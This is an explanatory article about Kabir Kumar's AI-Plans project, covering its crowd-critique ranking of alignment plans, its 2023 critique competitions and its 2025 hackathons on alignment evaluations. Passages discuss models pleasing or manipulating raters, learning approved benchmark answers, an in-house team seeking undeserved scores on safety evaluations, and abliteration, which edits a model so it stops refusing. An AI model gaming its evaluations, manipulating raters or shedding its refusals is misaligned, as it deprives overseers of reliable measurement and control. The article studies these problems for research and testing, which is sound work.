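# Kabir Kumar and AI-Plans, a platform for critiquing alignment plans

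## 2023: Kabir Kumar founds a public site for alignment plans

Kabir Kumar founded AI-Plans in 2023 as a website that collects proposals for making advanced AI safe and asks the public to point out the strengths and flaws of each one. The site started from a complaint that the proposals were scattered and that someone new to the field had no easy way to find out what they were or what was wrong with them. A small organisation grew up around the site and has since run competitions, hackathons, a research programme and events for lawyers.

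Kumar came from outside research, listing a background in DevOps (keeping software running and releasing new versions), administration and marketing on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. According to a funding application there for AI-Plans, Kumar had helped build a start-up from nothing to three branches and thousands of customers by going door to door. On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, Kumar also posted as Iknownothing, and under that name mentioned having no degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, "or the equivalent".

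### Alignment plans, and why they are hard to compare

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. People can check a chatbot's answer about train times, but they will struggle to check ten thousand lines of code or the design of a new drug. As long as people can follow what a system does, one that has learned to please them can look just like one that has learned to help them.

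An alignment plan is a published proposal or research agenda for solving all or part of this problem. One well-known plan is Constitutional AI, from the company Anthropic. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is then trained towards the answers they prefer. Constitutional AI hands much of the rating to an AI, which compares answers with a written list of principles, the "constitution". In AI-Plans' *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques*, a collection from December 2023, Lorenzo Venieri identifies one strength and one vulnerability of this plan, the two kinds of critique that the site uses. The strength is that an AI can extend human judgement to answers too complex for a human to evaluate, so the training signal might stay reliable for longer. The vulnerability is that the principles may be too vague, and the AI may read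 them differently from the people who wrote them. Venieri compares this to the law, where people interpret the same statute differently and a judge or jury has to decide.

The same collection covers a quite different proposal, which specifies an agent's goals so that it gains nothing by pressing or guarding its own off switch. The critic who discusses it remarks that it seems hard to design any training that would produce such an agent. The proposal is a condition on an agent's goals, whereas Constitutional AI is a training method with experimental results. It's not obvious what it would mean for one to be better than the other, and a newcomer would first have to find both.

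Some readers doubted that anyone could do much about this. When AI-Plans posted a summary of the project on LessWrong, a commenter replied that slow understanding is normal in a maturing field. The commenter compared it to computer science, where so many people do complicated research that nobody expects to make it quick to learn who is doing what within a few months. Kumar agreed that the wording was off and changed "understanding" to "idea", so the sentence now said that it takes very long to get an idea of who is doing what and how good each plan is. A directory can plausibly help people find out who is doing what, but deciding how good each plan is requires judgement, and most of the site's design is an attempt to get that judgement from a crowd.

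### How the site works

In the founding post for AI-Plans, Kumar wrote that judging a plan is hard and can go wrong in many ways, but that judging a criticism of a plan might be simpler. A later funding page for the site adds that writing a critique takes less effort than developing a plan, and voting on a critique takes less effort than writing one. Users therefore vote only on critiques, and the site uses those votes to rank the plans.

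Any user may add a plan, whether or not the user wrote it, and any user may attach a strength or a vulnerability to it. Other users vote each critique up or down. Votes have different weights, since a user whose own critiques have done well has more "karma" and so counts for more. An author who thinks that a critique has an answer can select it and post a new version of the plan. In the original design, every criticism that the author did not select carries over automatically to the new version, on the assumption that the author has no solution to it. (This is a nice touch. It makes quiet omission impossible, though it also makes an author who finds a criticism silly carry it around indefinitely.)

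Kumar expected people to game the system and proposed some defences. Users could not vote on their own criticisms. The site would look for pairs of users whose votes on each other were suspiciously correlated, and might reduce the weight of those votes, which Kumar admitted could be complicated to code. Researchers who linked accounts from other research platforms could, with a moderator's approval, start with a slightly heavier vote.

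Kumar set an optimistic timetable of one week to finish the collection, fifteen days for scoring and ranking, and two months to start monthly cash prizes for the top-ranked plan and the best critics. By January 2024, AI-Plans was offering critics a leaderboard and badges, and awarding prize money through separate timed competitions.

The ranking rule changed early on. Under the first version, the site would add up the points of all the criticisms of a plan and put the plan with the lowest total at the top. That rule rewards obscurity, because a plan that nobody has read has no criticisms. Kumar soon replaced it with one that also counts what is good about a plan:

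*plan score = total score of its strengths − total score of its vulnerabilities*

This is better, but it can rank a plan with a fatal flaw above a plan without one. Suppose Plan A has six modest strengths, such as being clearly written and easy to try, each with a score of 5. It also has a vulnerability with a score of 20, because the method stops working once the AI can tell a test from real use. Plan A scores 30 − 20 = 10. Plan B has one strength with a score of 8 and one small vulnerability with a score of 3, so it scores 5 and ranks below Plan A.

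More voters would not fix this, because a critique's score measures its weighted support, not how much its point matters. If every voter endorses every critique of Plan A, the fatal flaw counts once and the strengths count six times. The old problem with obscurity also partly remains, since a plan with no critiques scores zero and so ranks above every plan with a negative total.

The project did collect the missing quantity elsewhere. Critics in the December 2023 collection rated, from 0 to 100, how important their point would be if it were true, but the ranking rule does not use that rating. AI-Plans restated the rule unchanged in January 2024, and the features it then announced for a rebuilt site (critiques of critiques, and annotation without a second sign-up) did not change the calculation.

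A rule that lets minor merits cancel a fatal flaw hardly matters to readers who open a plan's page and read the critiques, because they will see the flaw there. It matters for people who look only at the ranking, since they can more easily mistake a fatally flawed plan for a promising one. Kumar had such people in mind from the start. An early pitch suggested that engineers could use the ranking to decide which companies to work for. In the first funding request, AI-Plans' *Ranked contributable compendium of alignment plans*, Kumar named the risk that a wealthy, incautious person might see a promising plan at the top of the leaderboard and spend heavily on using it to build a superintelligence.

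### Ruby's objections

Ruby, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, wrote the most careful criticism of the project in the comments under the founding post. Ruby liked the idea, had thought about something similar for LessWrong, and wanted the project to succeed.

Ruby worried that voting would push good criticisms to the top only if the voters had good judgement. Karma weights don't solve this, because the early voters decide who earns karma. If they reward confident but shallow criticism, shallow critics gain weight and the site favors such criticism even more. Ruby also predicted that many authors, perhaps most, would feel that the criticisms of their plans missed the point and would not want to appear in a ranking.

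Ruby also argued that many plans depend on far more context than they seem to. Ruby's example was the researcher Paul Christiano, whose proposals, according to at least one person, make decent sense only after many hours of talking to him. One of these proposals is about getting a model to reveal what it knows, and Ruby was unsure whether even a 200-page document had fully conveyed its ideas. If this is right, the people who can criticise a plan usefully are mostly those who already work close to it, while an open website will mostly attract people who don't.

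Ruby's last point was about the categories. Much alignment research is narrower than a plan and investigates a concept or technique that might be useful in one. A good criticism often has the form "you assume X, but it's not clear that X is true". The right response is to investigate X, but the site prompts the author to revise the plan so that it no longer needs X.

Kumar responded to the point about context by saying that if readers cannot understand a plan from its text, the plan has "a vulnerability in communication". He argued that anyone serious about solving the problem should make clear what the plan is, what it is supposed to solve and how, and called failing to do so "silly for any serious strategy". He added that once somebody posts the vulnerability on the site, the author can fix it.

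Kumar's reply has some merit. A company that asks the public to accept its approach to a dangerous technology should be able to write the approach down, and "you would have to talk to us for a few weeks" is a poor answer to give a regulator. But the reply strays a little from Ruby's question, which was whether outsiders can tell if an idea is good. A reader who marks a plan as unclear has found a flaw in the document, but not necessarily in the idea. If unclear writing loses points, the ranking partly measures writing, and a bad plan can outrank a good one because it is better explained.

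Kumar's answers to the other objections were weaker. He reported that quite a few researchers were posting their own plans, which suggests that some authors didn't mind being ranked, though volunteers are the least likely to mind. The competitions, judged by named experts, supplied some of the judgement that the site's ordinary voters might lack. Kumar didn't address the mismatch between research and "plans", and the December 2023 collection supports Ruby on this point. The category does some harm there, because critics have to start by explaining that the work under review isn't really a plan. Two contributors begin their review of an OpenAI paper, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, by warning that readers should take it as a case for further research and not as a solution. They also say that Constitutional AI was never meant to solve alignment once and for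 all.

### Growth and money

Ruby and others also doubted that people would use the site. Austin Chen of Manifund declined to fund it in 2023 for this reason. Chen wrote that sites that coordinate other people's work are worth little until many people use them, and that few people use them before then. Chen said that hundreds of users, or a few very passionate ones, might be persuasive. Kumar replied that after less than a week of outreach four alignment researchers were very interested, and that almost everyone had been encouraging except two sceptics, who thought either that alignment is impossible or that nobody can judge a plan without being able to test it. Kumar called both points very important.

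By the published figures, the collection grew quickly and then stopped growing. According to an early summary, the site had over 50 plans, was adding at least 20 more every day, and aimed for up to 1,000. By the first competition, in August 2023, it had over 100. In September AI-Plans reported more than 180 AI safety papers on the site, and it also claimed over 180 plans in a request for $10,000 written after the second competition. Yet the figure for January 2024 is "100+" plans, with more than 150 critiques. The lower number may only be looser rounding. Either way, the site was far short of 1,000 plans, and it had roughly one to one and a half critiques per plan, which is too few for a ranking based on summed votes to mean much.

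All of this was done with very little money. Kumar requested the first grant, $500 in prize money for the August 2023 competition, through Manifund and described it as the site's first and only outside funding up to then. Later funding pages credit $500 for the same event to a donor called AI Safety Strategy. These are almost certainly the same grant, because the whole prize fund was $500, AI-Plans' announcement of the event refers readers to the Manifund proposal, and the $10,000 request mentions only the AI Safety Strategy money.

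A private donor then gave £4,000, or about $5,000. Of this, $2,000 paid for prizes at the next two competitions and the rest for development of the site. Manifund's records show two further donations to AI-Plans, one of $5,000 and one of $370 from Baird, a Manifund user. The $5,000 donation is probably not the private gift counted twice, though the amounts are similar, because the appeal on Manifund already lists the private gift as money received and explains its use. If they are separate, the site had received just under $11,000 in all.

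Chen had warmed to the project by the time of that appeal, approving it and praising the progress on the site's design. Another supporter, Greg Colbourn, said the site was useful for illustrating that there are basically no viable alignment plans if advanced AI arrives soon, which in his view is why the world needs a pause.

The site continued after this period but did not become the centre of Kumar's work. In a later post on *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, a running page of brief and mostly undated LessWrong posts, he appealed for a designer and described AI-Plans as an alignment research lab that was still trying to build a peer review platform alongside its events. He admitted that visitors to the website would find almost nothing about the lab's research. In another post, seeking a co-founder for courses for lawyers, he called alignment research "a much lower priority" for the moment.

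## 2023 to early 2024: competitions to criticise the plans

AI-Plans held three competitions in 2023, which Kumar called critique-a-thons, to get more and better critiques than visitors to the site were leaving unprompted. They ran from 1 to 10 August, 17 to 27 September and 16 to 18 December. In each one, participants wrote critiques of alignment plans for a panel of judges, and the best critiques won small cash prizes. AI-Plans itself grew out of an idea for a similar event, a hackathon to disprove alignment plans.

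### August and September: a checklist, then a debate

On Manifund, Kumar set out a schedule for the August event. Participants spent the first two days writing a shared list of ways an alignment plan can go wrong, using existing research and their own ideas. Over the next two days, each of them picked a few plans and matched each plan to as many as five vulnerabilities, giving evidence from its text and their confidence as a percentage. They then argued in pairs for four days, with one partner defending a proposed vulnerability and the other questioning it. They swapped sides after the first day and later changed partners. In the last two days, they checked each other's reasoning for faulty logic and missing evidence.

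Swapping sides is the best idea in the design. AI-Plans' *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans*, the announcement of the December event, explains that a participant who knows less than their opponent can reuse the opponent's arguments the next day and see how the opponent answers them. This partly addresses Ruby's worry that outsiders lack the context to criticise a plan, though it can't help if neither participant has that context.

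Kumar seems to have been proudest of the shared list, the "Broad List of Vulnerabilities", and reported that several people had asked why nobody had made one before. Two critics in December opened with the same sentence, about plans that use "reward functions that do not accurately reflect human values", so this was probably an entry on the list. A reward function is the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training. If the scores come from human raters, a model can score well by exploiting what the raters fail to notice. Another December critique opened with a similarly styled sentence about plans that neglect the risk of an AI manipulating people, which may also come from the list.

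A checklist helps newcomers spot known problems, but it also encourages them to pick a problem first and look for evidence afterwards. AI-Plans judged critiques on accuracy, precision, clear communication, evidence and novelty, and people who all work from the same list of known problems are unlikely to produce much novelty.

Twenty people had signed up for the August event when it began. They produced more than 40 critiques, and eleven became finalists. Kumar then had to ask on LessWrong for more people to judge them. Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, had already helped, as had Aishwarya G, who facilitated courses on AI governance, and some independent researchers.

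The September event kept the format but added a list of strengths alongside the list of vulnerabilities. AI-Plans suggested preparatory reading, including an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI and a well-known list of reasons to expect disaster. The event received more than 70 submissions. AI-Plans later said in a funding request that submissions were growing by 75% with each round, but this was based on only two rounds. The number of submissions also doesn't show how many people took part, since one person could write several. A participant in an earlier event, who had helped the project and admitted to a bias towards optimism, commented on the December announcement that engagement had been "very low". The commenter gave this as a reason to join, because the prizes would be easy to win.

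### December: better-known judges

The December event was shorter and had two stages. Until 16 December, participants added strengths and vulnerabilities to plans on the site, and AI-Plans promised $100, $60 and $40 to the people who added the most. Critiques that users had voted below zero did not count. Paying for quantity was a strange choice for a project whose main difficulty is quality, though the site did need content. In the second stage, pairs debated a critique for a day, swapped sides and wrote up the result, for prizes of $400, $250 and $150.

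AI-Plans first announced four judges: Park; Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on AI risk; Ramana Kumar, a DeepMind researcher; and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who headed the AI unit at the French organisation EffiSciences. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, joined later to judge communication. The results, published by January 2024, list the first four and an anonymous researcher at a major lab, but not Miles.

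The judges did not know who had written what. Most of them gave each critique one mark out of ten for accuracy and another for communication, while Soares gave a single mark. AI-Plans published fifteen critiques of eight papers and proposals, and these five had the highest averages:

| Critic | Work criticised | Ramana Kumar | Park | Segerie | Soares | Anonymous | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
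| Lorenzo Venieri | A DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences | 9, 9 | 8.5, 9 | 8, 5 | 5 | 5, 9 | 7.5 |
| NicholasKees and janus | Cyborgism | – | 9.5, 9 | 7, 4 | 5 | – | 6.9 |
| Alvin (second critique) | Path-specific objectives | 8.5, 8 | 9, 6 | – | 2 | – | 6.7 |
| Alvin (first critique) | Path-specific objectives | 8, 6 | 8, 8 | – | 2 | – | 6.4 |
| Momom2 and AIPanic | Weak-to-strong generalization | 9, 9 | – | 7, 7 | 2 | 4, 6 | 6.3 |

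Venieri won, and NicholasKees and janus came second. According to the results, the runners-up had also written the plan they criticised, Cyborgism, which proposes to speed up alignment research by having people use language models as thinking tools.

AI-Plans gave third place to Momom2 and AIPanic for "the third highest mean score", but by the published marks, both of Alvin's critiques of path-specific objectives (the off-switch proposal) had higher means. Those means weight every mark equally, so Soares, who gave one mark, counts half as much as a judge who gave two. If each judge's marks are averaged first, Alvin's better critique is still slightly ahead, at 5.9 against 5.8. The official placing may simply be a mistake.

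### The winning critique

Venieri reviewed *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a DeepMind paper about a weakness in how developers train models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters usually compare two answers and pick the better one. The usual method assumes that these choices can be turned into a score for each answer, and that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. It also assumes that a separate "reward model", trained to predict the scores, will give sensible scores to answers unlike those the raters saw. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

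The paper expresses both methods as one formula. Training maximises

*average of Ψ(p) − τ × (distance from the original model)*

where *p* is the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to an alternative, and τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. In both methods Ψ(p) is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. It is about 0.8 when *p* is 70%, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%.

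Suppose raters compare answers A and B three times and choose A every time. This would happen about a third of the time even if only 70% of all raters preferred A. But the preference in the data is 100%, which implies an infinite gain from choosing A. That gain outweighs any penalty, so a model that fits the data fully will never give answer B. It has overfitted by treating a small sample as certain. In practice the older method overfits less, because its reward model fits the data imperfectly and so never gives A an infinitely higher reward than B.

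DeepMind's alternative, called IPO, replaces Ψ(p) with *p* itself, which can't exceed 1. If the original model gave A and B equally often and τ is 0.25, training on the same three comparisons makes it give A about 88% of the time. A larger τ would keep it closer to 50%.

Venieri accepted all this but attacked the method's assumption that human comparisons are a good enough target once a model fits them properly. Raters make mistakes, and a small group of them can't represent a diverse society. A model can also behave badly in use even if every reward it received in training was correct. IPO doesn't solve these problems. Venieri added that it makes the reward model harder to examine, because the language model now fills that role itself, and a large general-purpose model is harder to understand than one with a single job.

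The main objection is right. If raters miss a bug in a confident answer and prefer it to a correct but hesitant one, IPO will teach the model that preference. But the same is true of nearly any method that learns from human ratings, and the paper was meant to fix overfitting, so the objection shows a limit on what IPO can do for alignment, not a fault in the method. The point about examining the model is only partly right. Evaluators can still work out an implied score for any answer by comparing how likely the trained and original models are to give it, but they can no longer test a reward model before training against it.

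Venieri's praise for IPO is less convincing than the criticism. Venieri suggests that IPO might reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) because it avoids reinforcement learning, but notes that experiments would have to check how much of the usefulness remains. If raters like flattery, though, IPO will train for flattery too. Venieri also credits IPO with removing the assumption that a reward model can handle unfamiliar answers, but if the language model is now the reward model, the same assumption applies to the language model.

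Ramana Kumar and Park gave the critique nearly full marks. The anonymous judge, whose assessment looks the fairest, gave it 9 for communication but 5 for accuracy, finding useful information alongside "several false or ungrounded claims". Segerie gave it 8 for accuracy and 5 for communication. Soares called it "a fine myopic summary" that said too little about what Soares calls "notkilleveryoneism", the problem of making sure AI doesn't kill everyone.

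### Experts who disagreed

Soares made that complaint about most of the entries. Soares marked fourteen critiques, and none got more than 5. The average was 2.5. The two that got a 5 came first and second in the competition, so they would have been the top two even if Soares had been the only judge. Lower down the ranking, the judges often had quite different ideas of what makes a good critique.

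The widest gap concerned a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build only AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Alvin objected that such proofs hold only for a simplified model of the world, and gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing the memory cells next to it. A program can be provably correct and still fail this way, because the proof treats memory as reliable. Segerie gave the critique 8.5 for accuracy and Soares gave it 0. In Soares's view the right objection is that nobody can state a theorem about a capable AI which, if proved, would convince us that it is safe. If Alvin is right, then better models of hardware would help, or keeping the AI in a controlled environment. If Soares is right, neither would. (Park declined to mark this one, because Tegmark was Park's mentor.)

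Soares also preferred a critique by Tetraspace, which averaged only 3.6, to the one that took third place. Both discussed the same OpenAI paper on weak models supervising strong ones. Tetraspace compared a model that reports what is true with one that reports what its supervisor would believe. The two give identical answers to every question the supervisor can judge correctly, so training on those questions can't distinguish between them. The anonymous judge, responding to the other critique of that paper, said this kind of worry was too pessimistic, since OpenAI's strong models had not simply copied their supervisors' errors. That result is evidence against the worry, but the supervisors in those experiments were small models, and a strong model trained on human writing may find human errors much easier to predict.

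The judges could also miss plain mistakes. The two critics who shared an opening sentence were reviewing a DeepMind method that trains a model until no rival model's answers would win a rater's approval more often than its own. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. One critic, TheAntithesis, argued that such equilibria can be harmful, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players who each act in their own interest both end up worse off. TheAntithesis also argued that some games, such as Hawk-Dove, have no equilibria. But in DeepMind's game one model's gain is exactly the other's loss, so they can't both end up worse off, and Hawk-Dove does have equilibria. The other critic, Tetraspace, made the sounder point that people's ratings stop reflecting their preferences once a model can manipulate them. TheAntithesis's critique averaged 4 and Tetraspace's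 2.5. Segerie reasonably found Tetraspace's version "pretty convoluted to read", but also marked it lower for accuracy. Neither Segerie nor Soares mentioned the game theory errors in their published comments.

### What came of the critiques

AI-Plans had promised to pass the key points back to researchers to help them improve their plans. The public record shows submissions and judgements, but no revised plans. When AI-Plans applied for money in January 2024, it described a feature that lets authors answer critiques with a new version of their plan, and said the site had already been useful to several researchers. It gave no example of an author who had answered a critique this way. Such an example would have been the application's best evidence, so there probably wasn't one.

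This isn't very surprising, since most of the December critiques concerned papers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other established groups, whose authors had little reason to open an account on a small website and post a new version. Those who did engage included NicholasKees and janus. AI-Plans could fairly claim to be fast, since it had detailed critiques of OpenAI's paper ready within weeks.

Seth Herd, a research associate at the University of Colorado Boulder who took part in the first event, later became an adviser to AI-Plans. But Herd was already a researcher, and AI-Plans named nobody who had entered the field through a critique-a-thon. The events did give newcomers a reason to read a technical paper closely and argue both sides of it with a stranger. Most of the December critics also received written comments from Soares, which are hard to get.

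## 2025: from judging plans to testing how alignment is measured

By the middle of 2025, Kumar had read more than 120 alignment plans, and he wrote on LessWrong that nearly all of them make no attempt at what he calls the hard part of alignment. He was asking for money to run a research programme on that part, so he had a reason to describe the field as empty. But he seems to have meant it, because AI-Plans spent much of the year on a different problem, how to tell whether a plan had worked.

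For Kumar, the hard part is giving a model values that still hold when it becomes far more capable. If a chatbot refuses dangerous requests only because it recognises the kinds its trainers penalised it for answering, it may stop refusing in a situation they didn't foresee. Posting as Iknownothing, Kumar had earlier objected to calling a model aligned just because its output looks right. He thought people should also have a strong idea of what its values are and how it got them.

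On LessWrong, Kumar asked whether the crux was a "flawless" method of keeping an AI system pointed at good things forever, and whether that would need a mathematical proof. No current training method has such a proof, and many plans were never meant to supply one, so the verdict on the 120 plans depends partly on how high Kumar sets the bar. Soares's objection from the December 2023 competition, that nobody can yet state the theorem to be proved, also applies here.

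He also tried a more practical definition. A solution would make a model do one set of things as much as it can and avoid another set, and people could change both sets freely. A commenter liked this as a target but said the larger problem is how to hit it. Kumar agreed this was hard and said he had only wanted a definition. He preferred rigid definitions because they can be tested with less ambiguity.

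The verdict is hard to test. One of Kumar's to-do lists includes a review of 108 alignment plans, but he chose another task from the list that day, and the review doesn't seem to have appeared. It could have given readers a list to check, showing which plans attempt the hard part and why the others don't count. The closest substitute, the December 2023 collection, covers only eight works.

### What a good test would measure

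An alignment evaluation, or "eval", is a test meant to measure a model's values or preferences rather than its abilities. *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, AI-Plans' announcement of its first hackathon on the subject, explains why such tests are difficult. When developers train a model on text that expresses certain values, and its prediction errors fall, the model has learned something about those values. But the fall in errors doesn't show whether the model holds those values as a moral person does, or is parroting them and has other values that would emerge at a larger scale or with greater power.

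Kumar set out his criteria for a good evaluation in a note, and he warned that much of it was unfinished. The first is that the evaluation measures one specific thing. He thinks of an evaluation as a search, and if a search responds to several things at once, you learn little from a response. A low score for "honesty", for example, might mean that a model lies, doesn't know the answer, or gives in when a user pushes back. These problems call for different remedies, so they need different tests.

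Kumar then asks what data the evaluation uses, and ranks four kinds from least to most informative:

- Outputs are the text that the model writes.
- Logits are the scores it gives to every possible next word or piece of a word, which show how close it came to writing something else.
- Activations are the numbers inside the network while it processes a particular input.
- Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the network responds to any input.

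The order makes sense because the weights and the input together determine the activations, which determine the logits, which determine how likely each output is, and information can be lost at every step. Kumar adds that the more informative data are harder to measure, but thinks serious evaluators would make the effort. He treats the difficulty mostly as a matter of effort, which seems too optimistic. Anyone can read an answer, but a researcher with all of a model's weights has billions of numbers and only a partial idea of what they mean.

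His last criterion is red-teaming, deliberately searching for ways to make the test fail. He asks whether the creators tried this at all, and whether he can think of a better attack in fifteen seconds. He expects people who do a little red-teaming to become far too confident in their results.

Most existing benchmarks use a fixed list of questions, which Kumar thinks limits what they can reveal. In notes for the first hackathon, he wrote that an aligned model must hold its preferences robustly, so they survive outside attacks and any number of new versions. It must also hold them faithfully, as its own preferences and not as one more fact, like the number of cats in Paris. A fixed list is poorly suited to checking either, because it covers only the situations its writers thought of, and once it is public, a model can learn the approved answers during training.

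The lists can also have more ordinary flaws. When Kumar looked for data to change a model's preferences, he found that one dataset with "preferences" in its name consisted of coding, maths and general knowledge. In another, many of the approved and rejected answers were almost the same. He wanted clearer examples, such as a user who may have run someone over, with "call the police" as the approved answer and "hide the body" as the rejected one. He also sketched a dataset to make a model prefer red things, which would be useful because a researcher who later found that the model strongly preferred red bricks could be fairly sure the dataset was the cause.

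Fixed lists do make models' scores easy to compare, because every model gets the same questions. A test that generates new situations by a fixed rule keeps most of this advantage, and one team at the first hackathon built tests of this kind.

### The evaluation hackathons

AI-Plans held two week-long, volunteer-run hackathons on alignment evaluations in 2025, from 25 January to 2 February and from 26 April to 3 May. The page for the second, *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, lists 159 attendees. Kumar says both events had more than 150 people, but AI-Plans calls these sign-ups in its recruiting messages, and fewer people probably finished a project. AI-Plans later said that two teams, or about ten people, kept working together.

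Martin Leitgab, a participant in the April event, described its format in a testimonial for *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*, the announcement of AI-Plans' later research programme. Several sessions beforehand helped people find teammates, and teams could choose different research directions and continue after the week ended. Leitgab's team turned its project into a paper that was accepted by a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In some of its later publicity, AI-Plans says only that a team presented at ICML, which sounds more impressive because workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference.

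Before the first event, Kumar wrote down two questions for its judges. The first was whether a benchmark really measures alignment, in the sense of a problem that kills everyone if we get it wrong. The second was whether a team that had found a way to "deceive" a benchmark had really deceived it, or had "somehow done alignment". The second question is a good one because a team that finds an easy way to raise a model's score on an honesty test may have exposed a bad test or made the model more honest, and they can't tell which from the score alone.

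Kumar announced another hackathon for 1 November, this time on red-teaming existing evaluations and building more robust ones.

### Are language models "maximizers"?

In an appeal for a designer, Kumar wrote that AI-Plans' events had led to "several alignment breakthroughs". The first on his list was a team "finding out that LLMs [large language models] are maximizers". He almost certainly meant *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025). Pihlakas and Kuriakose did most of the work at the January hackathon, without outside funding. They had also presented it on LessWrong with Datta Gupta, in *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (2025). Pihlakas thanks Kumar in a plan for follow-up research, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*.

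The experiments concern an old worry that an AI system told to pursue something will pursue it without limit. Living things mostly don't behave like this, because too much food or heat harms them just as too little does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose used four simple simulations to test whether two small language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, can detect when they have enough. Each model ran each simulation ten times, for 100 steps each. At every step, the model received a few numbers, replied with one or two, and then received a reward.

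In one simulation, each of two models harvested potatoes, which regrew faster if more were left. One model took too few and the other took too many, though it never wiped them out. In another simulation, each model had to keep a single bodily level near a target while random shocks pushed it up and down, and both mostly managed. The serious failures came when the models had two goals at once.

In the two-goal version of the bodily simulation, the model had to keep two independent levels, A and B, near their targets. It could add to either level but not subtract. These are some of the steps from one of GPT-4o mini's runs:

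| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 287 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

B was already far too high at step 28, so the model should have added nothing and waited. Instead, it added more and more, with a few interruptions, until B was almost 11,000 above its target.

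In the last simulation, the model divided ten units per step between two goods. The more it had of either good, the less each additional unit was worth, so a balanced split was best. In some runs the prompt explained this, which improved performance considerably overall. But in one of those runs, GPT-4o mini started at 5 and 5, moved to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and reached 0 and 10 by the sixth step, where it stayed for the rest of the run.

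These failures are real and quite strange, but I don't think "maximizers" is the right word for them. The prompt for the bodily simulation specified unlimited supplies, so a model maximizing B could have requested a million units immediately. GPT-4o mini requested 15, then 20, then 25. In the other run, its first number went 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Both look more like a text predictor continuing a number sequence than an agent trying to get as much as possible.

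Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer this self-imitation as one of four possible explanations. The others are that models fall back on maximising because reinforcement learning assumes it by default, that they struggle to represent two goals, and that long repetitive tasks push them into something like stress or boredom. A later abstract for *BioBlue* favours self-imitation but leaves open why the problem appears only with more than one goal.

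According to the paper, the models also neglected one goal while maximising the other. This fits the division of goods, but not the paper's three runaway examples from the two-level simulation, where the model could still manage one level quite well after it lost control of the other. In every row shown, A stays within 12 units of its target. At step 100 in the run above, A had fallen 6 below its target, and the model added 6.

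There are other reasons for caution. The models were prompted to "optimise for the best rewards" and to reply only with numbers, so they could not reason in writing. A model that could might well detect that it was thousands of units over its target. The paper includes selected failures but no overall failure rates, though the full data is public. Some runs went well to the end. Both models were small, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

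A reader of the LessWrong version called the result "pretty important if the methods support your interpretations", which seems about right. The paper's phrase, "runaway-optimiser-like", is more careful than Kumar's summary. The paper reports an interesting failure in two small models and makes it easy for others to check, which is good work for a week but not a breakthrough in alignment.

### The other claimed breakthroughs

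Kumar also listed "one of the first" evaluations of language models to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A researcher at JPMorgan Chase, someone with a PhD in AI and a high school student built this evaluation, AbliterationBench, at the January hackathon. Abliteration edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. It works because refusals depend heavily on certain patterns in the model's activations, which an editor can find and remove. A benchmark built around abliteration can test how easy it is to remove a model's refusals, and so whether they are merely superficial.

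This is much closer to what Kumar asks for than BioBlue, which looks only at outputs. But Kumar gives no results for AbliterationBench, so his description establishes little beyond the idea. Researchers had also needed to measure refusal inside models to invent abliteration, so AbliterationBench was at most an early example of turning such measurements into a benchmark.

The remaining item on the list was a way to cheat every safety evaluation that relies on an API, the interface through which outsiders send questions to a company's model. An evaluator who sees only questions and answers has to trust the company about what happens in between, and a dishonest company could abuse that trust. This is a good argument for giving evaluators deeper access, but it doesn't show that companies cheat. It would also be hard for a hackathon team to establish that the method works on every such evaluation.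 By the time of the appeal, AI-Plans also had an in-house team trying to get undeserved high scores on hundreds of safety evaluations.

### The meta plan

Kumar combined these ideas in what he called a "meta plan" for solving alignment. First, people repeatedly attack alignment evaluations, discard those that fail, and build better ones. Researchers then use the surviving evaluations to compare ways of training values into a model. Finally, they look for a theory that explains why some methods score higher and predicts how new ones will score.

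For the comparison, AI-Plans began making versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The versions differ only in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Kumar had complained that people mostly test finished models from different companies, which differ in so many ways that nobody can say what caused a difference in their scores. Using versions of a single model avoids most of this problem.

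Suppose that researchers give three copies different post-training and run two evaluations on them (the numbers are invented):

| Copy | Evaluation X | Evaluation Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92 | 60 | 76 |
| Second | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Third | 60 | 80 | 70 |

The first copy looks best. Then a red team trains another copy to recognise the style of X's questions, and it scores 95 on X but behaves no better elsewhere. The researchers drop X, and now the third copy looks best. A theorist who thinks they know why must predict Y's score for a fourth method before anyone tries it. If the theorist predicts 75, a score of 74 is some reason to trust the theory, but a score of 40 is not.

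Kumar would rank theories by how well they predict, how little they assume and how they do in peer review. He later added that testable assumptions matter more than simple ones. He ultimately hopes for a mathematical proof clear enough for many people to criticise. This last step is the weakest part of the plan. Scores from a few Qwen copies might support a rule about models of that size, but the hard part of alignment concerns models far more capable than any the researchers can test.

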